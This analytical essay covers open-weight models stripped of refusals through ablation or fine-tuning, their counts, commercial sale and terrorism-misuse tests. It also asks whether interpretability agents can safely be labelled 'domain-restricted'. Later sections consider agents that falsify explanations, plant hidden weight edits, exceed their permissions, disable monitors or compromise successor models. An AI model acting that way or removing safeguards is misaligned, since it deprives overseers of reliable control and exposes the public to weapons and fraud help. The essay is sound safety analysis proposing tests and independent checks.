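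Two of the four available counts come with a full description of their method. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, ran a similar search and used GPT-5 to sort the results. The other two come from Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR news story, and from NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

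| Source | Count | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | Up to 9 September 2025 | Text-generating models found by keyword, including repackaged copies |
| 10a Labs | 12,360 | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Models, repackaged copies, merged models and training data |
| Michigan Public | Over 6,000 | May 2026 | "Abliterated" models listed on Hugging Face |
| NCITE | More than 5,000 | September 2026 | "Abliterated" models, no method given |

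The NPR story attributes the figure of over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024, to Hugging Face's own listing, though some accounts attribute it to NCITE. The story credits NCITE only with finding that abliterated models outnumber those modified in other ways. NCITE's figure, published three months later, is lower. Both figures are round minimums, so they don't strictly conflict, but neither comes with enough detail to be checked.

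The larger totals consist mostly of copies. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs counted, 3,471 held newly modified models and 8,164 held compressed versions of them, which other people had made to run on ordinary computers. No human checked GPT-5's sorting. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", which do not necessarily mean that anyone removed a safeguard.

Sokhansanj also recorded about 43.1 million downloads. Downloads can exceed users, since a person may download the same model again on a new machine. The total is close to the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5 7B. The repositories made up less than half a per cent of the more than 2 million on the site.

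The labels seem mostly accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The published copies that Young tested also rarely refused.

Removing these models from the internet is difficult. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs expects such models to survive in copies on other accounts and sites. It also argues that acting against the few accounts that repackage models would be more effective than acting against the many that modify them.

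### When the technique became a tool

In November 2025, people began using a new program that automates refusal-direction ablation. According to 10a Labs, about 89 newly modified models were published a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, while the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The program accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole four and a half months, people were still making about 155 models a month in other ways, up from 89, so the program probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

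10a Labs writes that removing refusals used to require working knowledge of a model's internals. This was true of ablation but not of fine-tuning, which at least one prolific producer had been using since January 2024. Ablation no longer requires such knowledge either.

Demand for models without refusals was already growing before the ablation program appeared. The growth began at about the time when another service made modified models much easier to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use models without refusals. The number of new projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious, for instance because they were designed for fraud or for writing malware. The rest could have legitimate or harmful uses. A project's existence doesn't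 show that anyone has committed a crime with it.

Criminals were also using such models before ablation became common. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of 212 malicious services that used language models, some of them uncensored, for tasks such as writing phishing emails. That study appeared in August 2024, only two months after the paper by Arditi and colleagues, so the uncensored models had probably been modified by methods other than ablation.

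Observation can therefore show that modified models are easy to get and that many people want them, but not how much harm is due to knowledge of models' internals. Working that out would require knowing how many crimes involved a modified model, how its maker removed the refusals, and whether the criminal would have managed as well with a fine-tuned model or a misleading prompt. Even the removal method is often unknown, and 10a Labs found no sign of it for 21% of the newly modified models.

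### Selling access

Many of the modified models are small. In 10a Labs' data, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The largest open-weight models need much more expensive hardware, but a company can run one and sell access to it. This was still rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a major marketplace for hosted models.

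In September 2026 Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that shares its name with the technique, launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company used orthogonalisation, the permanent form of refusal-direction ablation. This is a clear case of a business selling the product of interpretability research. 10a Labs had already described another company that commissioned a model without refusals and offered it to paying customers.

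The start-up says it changed only the refusals. The experiments described earlier support a weaker claim, since ablation can have side effects.

The company's stated purposes are offensive cybersecurity work, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, quotes a co-founder who wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. The company's case has some basis, because many customers objected when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. The company told Gizmodo that its own models will not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

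Critics agree that excessive refusals are a nuisance but do not accept that removing the safeguards is the answer. Gizmodo's article calls that approach reckless. An investor it quotes expects a grey market in modified versions of mainstream models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. A federal scheme for checking new models before release is voluntary and exempts open-weight models.

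The defence has some force for security work, where a professional may need a working attack to test a system, but it justifies access only for professionals. The operator of a hosted service could enforce that limit because it can see requests and turn customers away, which nobody can do once a person has downloaded a model. The company has meanwhile moved toward a wider market. Wright (2026) reported in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that it launched a cheaper version in October, while website operators were rushing to fix two serious flaws in the programming language PHP.

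### Terrorism

Much of the public concern about modified models is about terrorism. In April 2026, NCITE researchers invited members of Congress to question several such models about attacks and explosives, and the models gave detailed answers. At a second demonstration in September, a congressional staffer asked a model for a plan of attack and then whether to carry it out, and the model answered yes. Samuel Hunter, who helps lead the project, told NPR that he worries more about this kind of encouragement than about the information, particularly for someone with no other social contact. The demonstrations show that the models comply with such requests, but not that the plans would work.

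In a pilot published in July 2026, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The testers worded each one in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as research.

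Two of the 27 models were publicly available ones from which someone had removed the safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across the whole sample, models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Around a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would have provided.

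The two modified models were clearly the most compliant in the pilot, but a person willing to lie about their reasons, or to try several models, can get some of the same help without them. When the stated purpose of a request changed from harm to research but its technical content stayed the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 60% of more than 130 AI systems failed a later, larger test by the same organisation. The modified models' figures of 89% and 100% do not measure the contribution of knowledge about model internals, because Tech Against Terrorism uses "abliteration" broadly, for removing a model's capacity to refuse.

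The organisation also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with a plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

These cases do not show that anyone used an edited model. The tracker covers all AI assistance, and the published totals do not separate modified models from ordinary ones. Michigan Public reports that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards in place to plan mass violence. Even when a case is linked to a death, the attack might have succeeded without AI.

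The tracker can't rule out the use of edited models either. Use of a commercial chatbot leaves records with the company that runs it, but a model run on someone's own computer may leave none outside that machine, so investigators are less likely to learn about it. The evidence of terrorists using modified models is anecdotal. For example, the Counter Extremism Project told NPR that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The claim may be untrue, and it doesn't show how anyone had modified the model.

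In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), the terrorism researchers Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform the threat they pose. They think many of the predicted threats are hypothetical and come from imagining the worst case. They point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

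The director of Tech Against Terrorism agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. The director argues that a powerful open-weight model without refusals, running on private hardware, meets all of those criteria, and that no company can monitor or withdraw it. The director adds that small amounts of help and encouragement can accumulate over a long conversation with someone who is already becoming radicalised.

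This is a good argument that terrorists might adopt modified models, but a weaker one that the models would let them do something new. It also combines two advantages that are hard to get together, because a model that is cheap and runs at home is usually small. The director concedes that an individual could not run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on home hardware. A hosted service removes that obstacle, but the company running it could keep records. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, still treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as a future event.

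### Backdoors nobody has looked for

None of the surveys and tests above documents a weight-edited backdoor in a public model, but none of them looked for one. 10a Labs classified repositories without testing the models for hidden behaviour, and Sokhansanj tested only whether models complied with harmful requests. Keyword searches can find models without refusals because their makers usually advertise what they have done, whereas someone who plants a backdoor has good reason to hide it.

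Even a complete absence of reports would be weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how likely a report would be if they did exist:

odds after = odds before × P(no report | backdoors exist) / P(no report | none exist)

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that such backdoors are in circulation, and that anyone who planted one would have a 10% chance of being found out by now. If no one has been found out, the probability that the backdoors are in circulation falls to about 47%, ignoring false alarms. If the chance of discovery were 90%, it would fall to about 9%.

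The chance of discovery is probably closer to the low figure. A user is unlikely to type a well-chosen trigger by accident, and ordinary tests can miss the change, as they did when Tanveer altered Phi-2. Models without refusals are especially hard to check, because a comparison with the original would show altered weights throughout the network even if the maker had only removed the refusals. Compression doesn't reliably remove backdoors, since some of those that Dabholkar and colleagues studied survived it. Three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies, so a backdoor added by one of them could spread widely.

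If someone did find a backdoor in a public model, they would still have to work out how it got there. Whoever released the model might have edited the weights directly, fine-tuned it on poisoned examples, or unknowingly passed on a backdoor from an earlier version. Only direct editing would be evidence that people outside the laboratory are using knowledge of internals to plant hidden behaviour.

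## Arguments about the danger and about the label "domain-restricted"

Every agent in the tests described earlier was a general-purpose model, so no experiment shows how safe an agent built only for interpretability would be. For now, there are only arguments. The older ones are about whether human researchers should publish what they learn about the insides of models.

### Whether to publish

When AI safety researchers debated this in 2023, they worried mainly about faster AI progress, not misuse. Someone who understands why a network works may be able to build a more powerful one, perhaps before anyone knows how to make it safe.

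One proposal was to decide how widely to share each finding by comparing how much it would help alignment with how much it would help people build stronger systems. Researchers would show the riskier findings to a small, trusted group first and publish the rest widely. Supporters of this proposal accepted that detailed understanding of networks had so far contributed little to AI progress, which came mostly from high-level insights and trial and error. But they expected that to change, because a tool that helped much with alignment could probably also be used to improve models. They also thought that a few publishing decisions would account for most of the effect, so a run of harmless papers would be weak evidence that the next important one would be harmless too.

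Others argued that researchers should keep private any interpretability work that could significantly advance AI capabilities, but could share it freely within a network of organisations that had promised not to use it for that purpose. They supported interpretability and conceded that secrecy would slow a young field that did not yet seem close to such insights. But they argued that if the field succeeded enough to matter, it would find serious capability improvements before it had made AI safe, and would need to have stopped publishing openly by then. Opponents replied that software tools improve when thousands of people use and fix them, and that so few people worked on interpretability that publishing was plainly worth it.

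A third view was that a project's danger depends on how much control it gives over a model. On this view, research that gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change it is dangerous, because developers can use the picture to get more out of their models while nobody gets better at steering them. Research tied to a method of steering is less dangerous.

This rule ranks findings in the wrong order when the concern is misuse. A criminal who can only read a model's activations gains little, but one who can reliably change the model's behaviour can remove its refusals. Refusal-direction ablation gives its user considerable control, so the rule would class it as one of the safer findings. Advice designed to slow AI progress therefore can't settle what an interpretability agent should be allowed to do.

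In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues are mainly concerned with misuse. They call interpretability methods "inherently dual-use". For example, attackers who know which internal mechanism produces refusals may be able to write requests that don't activate it, and a published list of the features a monitor tracks would help them avoid the monitor. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, to withhold some of them, and to help developers fix faults in deployed models first. But they oppose restricting the research itself, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

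Fixing the fault before publishing works well for a model on its developer's servers, but much less well for an open-weight model, because the fix doesn't reach copies people have already downloaded. Secrecy would also do little about ablation now, since researchers published the method in 2024 and a public program has since automated it. Interpretability agents weaken the case for secrecy further, because a person whose agent can find a mechanism on request doesn't need the paper that describes it. It then matters who can use the agent, and on which models. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a plan for an agent that corrects models permanently, Barez (2026) therefore asks for access controls as well as responsible disclosure.

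Access controls work only if the people with access can be trusted. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on censorship, that better methods for aligning a model also help anyone who wants to make it spread propaganda or suppress information. A government or company that runs its own model already has white-box access, so restricting outsiders' access would not stop it from using these methods that way.

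### Three meanings of "domain-restricted"

The label "domain-restricted" can refer to an agent's skill, its permissions or the harm it could do. An agent has *narrow skill* if it is good at interpretability and bad at nearly everything else. It has *narrow permissions* if the people running it limit which models it can access and what it can do to them. It has *narrow possible harm* if even the worst outcome would be minor outside its field. The definition at the start of this reference requires narrow possible harm, but people who argue for the label often cite only narrow skill or narrow permissions as evidence.

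A simple formula relates the three. Let S be the set of actions the agent is able to take, P the set its permissions allow, and D(a) the damage that action a would do:

worst-case harm = the largest D(a) among the actions a that belong to both S and P

Making S smaller lowers the result only if it removes the most damaging action. Someone whose only skill is opening safes can still rob a bank. Making P smaller works the same way, but this relies on the permissions holding. An agent that is also good at hacking might get around them, so a broad S can make P larger than its operators intended. D also depends on circumstances outside the agent, such as what the edited model can do and who receives it.

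Proposals to automate interpretability don't usually assume narrow skill. *Prospects for alignment automation*, which argues that AI will probably be able to automate the field, assumes AIs roughly as capable as research scientists at the leading AI companies. *How do we more safely defer to AIs* recommends handing safety work to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires. This recommendation and the "sweet spot" in *AI for AI safety* both limit how capable the AI is, not which subjects it knows. An AI within either limit could still be good at computer security, persuasion and much else.

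### The argument from intervention

Even if someone did build an agent with no skill outside interpretability, it could arguably still do wide-ranging harm. The agent has to test its explanations by intervening in the model. When it tests an explanation of how the model refuses requests, the intervention that confirms the explanation also stops the model from refusing. An agent that is good at its job can therefore disable a safeguard, and the harm depends on what the safeguard was preventing, which might be help with fraud or weapons.

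*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise that the agent must intervene. The paper is about causal claims in interpretability and uses refusal as its main example. As with the probes described earlier, observation can show only that certain activations go together with refusal, so a claim that they cause it requires an intervention. A claim about a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a particular request it answered, also requires assumptions about how the model works.

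A made-up example shows why observing a model isn't enough to tell what causes its refusals. Half of the model's requests are harmful, and it refuses 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. One activation is high on every harmful request and low on every harmless one, so it predicts refusal well. An agent then forces the activation low on all requests. If the activation plays no part in refusal, the model still refuses half of all requests. If the difference in refusals depends entirely on the activation, the model refuses only 10%. An agent that only watched the model would see the same thing in both cases. The test confirms that the activation causes the difference exactly when refusals of harmful requests fall from 90% to 10%.

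Not all interpretability work makes causal claims. An agent can label features by reading the texts that activate them, without changing the model. These labels can be useful, but they are weaker evidence than interventions provide. Joshi and colleagues note that a good label predicts when a feature is active without confirming what the feature does, and that automatic scores for such labels can be high even for random structure. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Human researchers evidently often use weaker tests, so an agent could do publishable work without intervening, but people would have less reason to rely on that work.

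An agent might also choose a harmless intervention, such as adding a suspected refusal direction and checking whether the model starts to decline ordinary questions. If it did, this would show that the direction is enough to produce refusals, but not that the model needs it to refuse a harmful request. Joshi and colleagues support testing both. An agent that chose only the harmless test would still have the skill to remove the safeguard, because it would know which direction to take away.

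When an agent tests a refusal mechanism by ablating it, the premise that a confirming intervention disables refusal is close to true by definition. But the effect lasts only as long as the ablation does, and the test shows only that refusals stopped on the requests the agent tried. An agent could also confirm the mechanism by measuring how likely a refusal is before the model writes an answer, which need not produce any dangerous text.

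Sabotage also requires less understanding than science does, because an intervention can succeed even when the explanation behind it is incomplete. An agent that explains models poorly could therefore still be good at sabotaging them, so low marks for its explanations are weak evidence that it is harmless.

The argument is less convincing for other kinds of harm. Confirming how refusal works involves switching it off, but writing a hidden behaviour into a model takes additional skill. None of the experiments described earlier gave a model a hidden long-term aim by editing its weights. It is also unclear how far skill learned on harmless subjects carries over to harmful ones. The standard method of comparing activations on two sets of texts works for refusal much as it does for grammar, so an agent trained only on grammar might manage both, but nobody seems to have tested this.

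Within these limits, the argument shows that narrow skill doesn't guarantee narrow harm. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, makes a similar point by listing the removal of safety mechanisms among the possible uses of interpretability tools. Critics mostly accept the point about skill but deny that much harm would follow.

### Replies to the argument

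The agent's operators can let it read a model's internals but not change them, so that it cannot remove a refusal however skilled it is. Barez describes several existing systems that work this way, translating activations into plain language. The restriction may also reduce the agent's usefulness only slightly at present, since the auditing agents in AuditBench gained no clear advantage from white-box tools.

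This is the strongest reply, though it means that the safety comes from the permissions. Those permissions may also become harder to restrict. Barez argues that the outcome of an intervention is the "ground truth" for interpretability, because a correct account of a fault should lead to a successful repair. If so, developers who want dependable explanations will continue to be tempted to let the agent intervene. Limiting the agent doesn't limit what people do with its findings, since a report that accurately identifies a refusal direction is useful to anyone who has the weights.

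Another reply is that the danger depends on which model is edited and who has access to it. Removing the refusals of a model that knows little about pathogens releases little knowledge of pathogens. If the developer keeps the edited copy on its own servers and then deletes it, nobody outside is affected. If the model is open-weight, people may already have published versions without refusals. Franco and colleagues similarly argue that their tracing method enables no new attacks on closed models, because it requires white-box access.

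All of this is correct and can make a particular project quite safe, but it describes the project, and the agent will probably be used on others. The same agent, with the same skills, could study a small public model this month and its developer's strongest unreleased model the next. The possible harm might then be far greater, but a label based only on the agent would not change.

Another reply is that fine-tuning already removes refusals cheaply, so an agent that edits internals adds little danger. The comparisons described earlier largely support this for a person who has downloaded the weights. It is less clear for an agent with bad aims, because the added danger depends on what else that agent could do. An AI that already runs its developer's training jobs gains little from permission to edit weights, since it could do similar damage through the training data, but an agent with no other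 access gains a great deal.

Finally, agents are not yet very good at editing model internals. Tan and colleagues found them well behind experts at choosing features for steering, and Marasini and colleagues found that they could not yet repair language models. These limits reduce the danger today, and a developer could reasonably rely on them for a short project. But they are a poor basis for a lasting label, because agents have been improving quickly, and *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* already reports better results on some tasks. Developers also want the limits to disappear, because an agent that is too weak to find out how refusal works cannot do the job they want it for.

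### One task under three permissions

A single task illustrates the difference that permissions make. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot that refuses too many harmless medical questions, and it asks an agent to explain what makes the chatbot refuse.

#### Reading activations

With read-only access, the agent can give the model harmless and harmful questions, compare the activations and report where they differ. It can show that the activations at a certain layer predict refusal, but not that they cause it. It might find, for example, that the medical questions resemble questions about poisons at that layer, which would already be a useful clue.

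A dishonest employee with access to the weights could use the report to find candidate directions to try. An outsider who obtained the report could at most look for requests that avoid the pattern it describes, and would need trial and error to learn whether the pattern matters.

An agent with bad aims could not alter the chatbot, but it could lie about it, for example by leaving out a suspicious feature or calling a compromised model clean. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts check a random sample of an agent's explanations, perhaps 5%. This would catch errors that affect many explanations. But if the agent falsified one explanation out of thousands, a 5% sample would miss it 95% of the time. With 14 false explanations, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about half (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Barez and colleagues also recommend other checks, such as generating each explanation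 several times and testing some by intervention. Repetition would reveal careless mistakes more readily than a lie the agent told consistently.

An agent labelled "read-only" must also be unable to edit the weights. In many weight-editing experiments, the agent receives the model's weights inside a programming environment, where it could edit its own copy even if instructed not to. To restrict the agent to reading, the company would have to keep the weights elsewhere and send it only the activations it requests.

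#### Intervening temporarily

The company now lets the agent change activations while the model runs, and restores the model after each test. The agent can ablate the suspected direction and see whether the refusals stop. It can also check whether a smaller change would stop the model from refusing the medical questions while leaving its other refusals in place. With these tests, the agent can explain the refusals much better than the read-only agent could.

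It also means that a version of the chatbot without refusals exists during the test. An employee who can see its replies could ask it for dangerous information. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of models that fill in text in any order, warns that someone with white-box access could also push a model toward biased or deceptive text that still reads fluently, in ways that aren't possible with simple prompting. The harm would end with the session, except that the employee would keep whatever the model had written. If the company returned only a measurement, such as the probability of a refusal, the employee would get much less.

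An agent with bad aims could itself ask the unrestrained model for help. This matters most when the agent is weaker than the model it studies, though being able to use a weaker agent is otherwise one of the attractions of automated interpretability. A weak agent might know nothing useful about computer intrusion, but the model might know a lot, and the agent would have the means to extract that knowledge. The agent's own narrow skill would therefore not be a reliable guide to what it could achieve.

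The risk also depends on which copy of the model the agent edits. If it intervened in the copy that answers customers, an attack or a mistake would affect them immediately. Using a separate copy with no connection to customers, and logging every intervention, removes most of that risk.

#### Saving edited weights

If the agent has permission to save its changes, it can repair the chatbot. Barez proposes a system of this kind for users such as family doctors. A doctor tells the agent in ordinary language that the model gives too much weight to a patient's age. The agent finds the components responsible, compares several edits, predicts their side effects and asks the doctor to approve one. It then changes the model permanently and tests the result, checking among other things whether the fault has come back in another form, such as a reliance on date of birth instead of age.

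A misuser would most want the saved file, because the company cannot recall it if it leaks. But a misuser might not need the file, because in Barez's design, corrections from one expert change the model for later users. Somebody posing as a doctor could request a false correction that affects other people's patients. Barez acknowledges that experts may pass on their biases and that two corrections that are harmless separately might combine to cause a new problem. Barez proposes a diverse pool of experts and continued monitoring.

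An agent with bad aims could make the requested repair and add a hidden change. The doctor's approval would offer little protection, because the system exists so that doctors don't have to understand the model's internals. They can judge whether the new medical answers are sensible, but not whether the edit also did something unrelated. Tests run by the same agent would not help much either, since the agent would know what it had hidden.

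Limits on the editing process may be less restrictive than they look. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the agent could run the model up to 50 times per search, could not use the gradients that ordinary training depends on, and could change only the weights inside the transformer's layers, not the model's input and output tables. But those layers contain the attention and MLP modules, where most of the edits described earlier were made. A cap on the number of runs makes searching harder but doesn't limit what a successful edit can do. A separate check on the finished model would be more useful, with a person or system other than the agent deciding whether to release it.

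### Successors and monitors

In the chatbot example, the edited model does only its own job. But some models influence other AI systems, and editing those carries risks that the usual replies don't cover.

A monitor is a model that checks another system's activity and raises an alarm when it detects something dangerous. Monitors are often small, because a company may need to run them on every conversation. An edit can release only the abilities the edited model has, but the harm from disabling a monitor depends on what the monitor guards. A small screening model might be unable to describe a weapon and still be the only safeguard stopping a user from getting that description from a larger model. The damage is also hard to notice, because a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report.

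Successors raise a different problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out how an automated programme of alignment research might work. Copies of one AI, called Agent N, help human researchers align the next and more capable one, Agent N+1. The programme then estimates

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage. In the plan in *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, the AIs would do virtually all of this work.

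If Agent N can also edit its successor, it both shapes that model and supplies some of the evidence about it. A flaw that gets through once can also affect every later generation. Suppose each handover carries a 5% chance, a figure invented for illustration, that a compromised successor passes its assessment. Over five handovers, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. After that, a compromised model helps to judge the next one, so later assessments are less likely to find the problem. Nobody knows the real figure, but an error rate that would be tolerable in one repair may be unacceptable in a chain of them.

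This can go wrong without bad intent, because an agent might misunderstand a mechanism, weaken it in the successor and report success. Anthropic considers some alignment research comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark can measure the result, which avoids relying on fallible human judgement. That is a good reason to start with such tasks, but benchmarks give less protection against a deliberate edit, since a well-made backdoor leaves the model's ordinary behaviour, and therefore its scores, almost unchanged.

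For these reasons, an agent that was labelled "domain-restricted" for repairing chatbots shouldn't keep that label when it edits successors or monitors. The people running it would need independent evidence about the edited model, from inspectors or other AI systems that the agent had no part in building.

### What would justify the label

A claim that an agent is domain-restricted is testable if it specifies the agent, its permissions and the models the agent will work on. The evidence needed depends on what is supposed to keep the harm small.

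If the agent is said to be safe because its skills are narrow, testers should look for dangerous abilities outside interpretability, such as hacking or manipulating people. They should try hard to bring out abilities the agent doesn't normally show, including by training it further. An agent that only declines to discuss hacking still has the ability, and someone could remove its refusals as with any other language model. Even very good results on these tests would not answer the argument from intervention, so testers would also have to examine what the agent can do to the models it studies.

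If narrow permissions are what restrict the agent, a separate team should try to make it exceed them. The team could have the agent try to obtain a copy of the weights, make a temporary change persist, or send information out of the test environment. The agent used in these tests should be at least as capable as the one that will do the work, because a weaker one could miss a gap that the real agent would find.

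The claim that the possible harm is narrow needs a more direct test. In an isolated setting, testers could instruct the agent to weaken a safeguard on the strongest model it will be allowed to study, using only its normal permissions. They should then measure what the altered model can accomplish, not just how often it complies, and compare the result with what a person could achieve by fine-tuning with the same money and time. If the agent adds almost nothing to what that person could do, the label "domain-restricted" is reasonable with respect to human misuse. The comparison is little help in judging the risk from an agent acting on its own aims, because such an agent might have no other way to alter the model.

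Assessing that danger requires evidence on whether someone would notice a harmful edit. Barez proposes introducing side effects on purpose to see whether the checks after an edit catch them, and testers could do the same with deliberately harmful edits that the agent has tried to conceal. They would need roughly 300 catches without a miss to be 95% confident that inspectors miss fewer than 1% of such edits, because inspectors who miss 1% still have about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By that standard, the seven altered models in the tampering audit described earlier were far too few. Even 300 catches would be evidence only about the kinds of edit that the testers tried.

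The label would also need to be reassessed whenever the agent or its target model changes. Barez and colleagues advise regulators to repeat earlier analyses when an interpretability system improves or someone fine-tunes the model it examined, and not to rely on results outside the conditions tested. Their advice concerns the accuracy of explanations, but it applies equally to safety, because a new version of the agent may have gained a skill its developer did not intend, and a new target model may have abilities that make an old skill dangerous.
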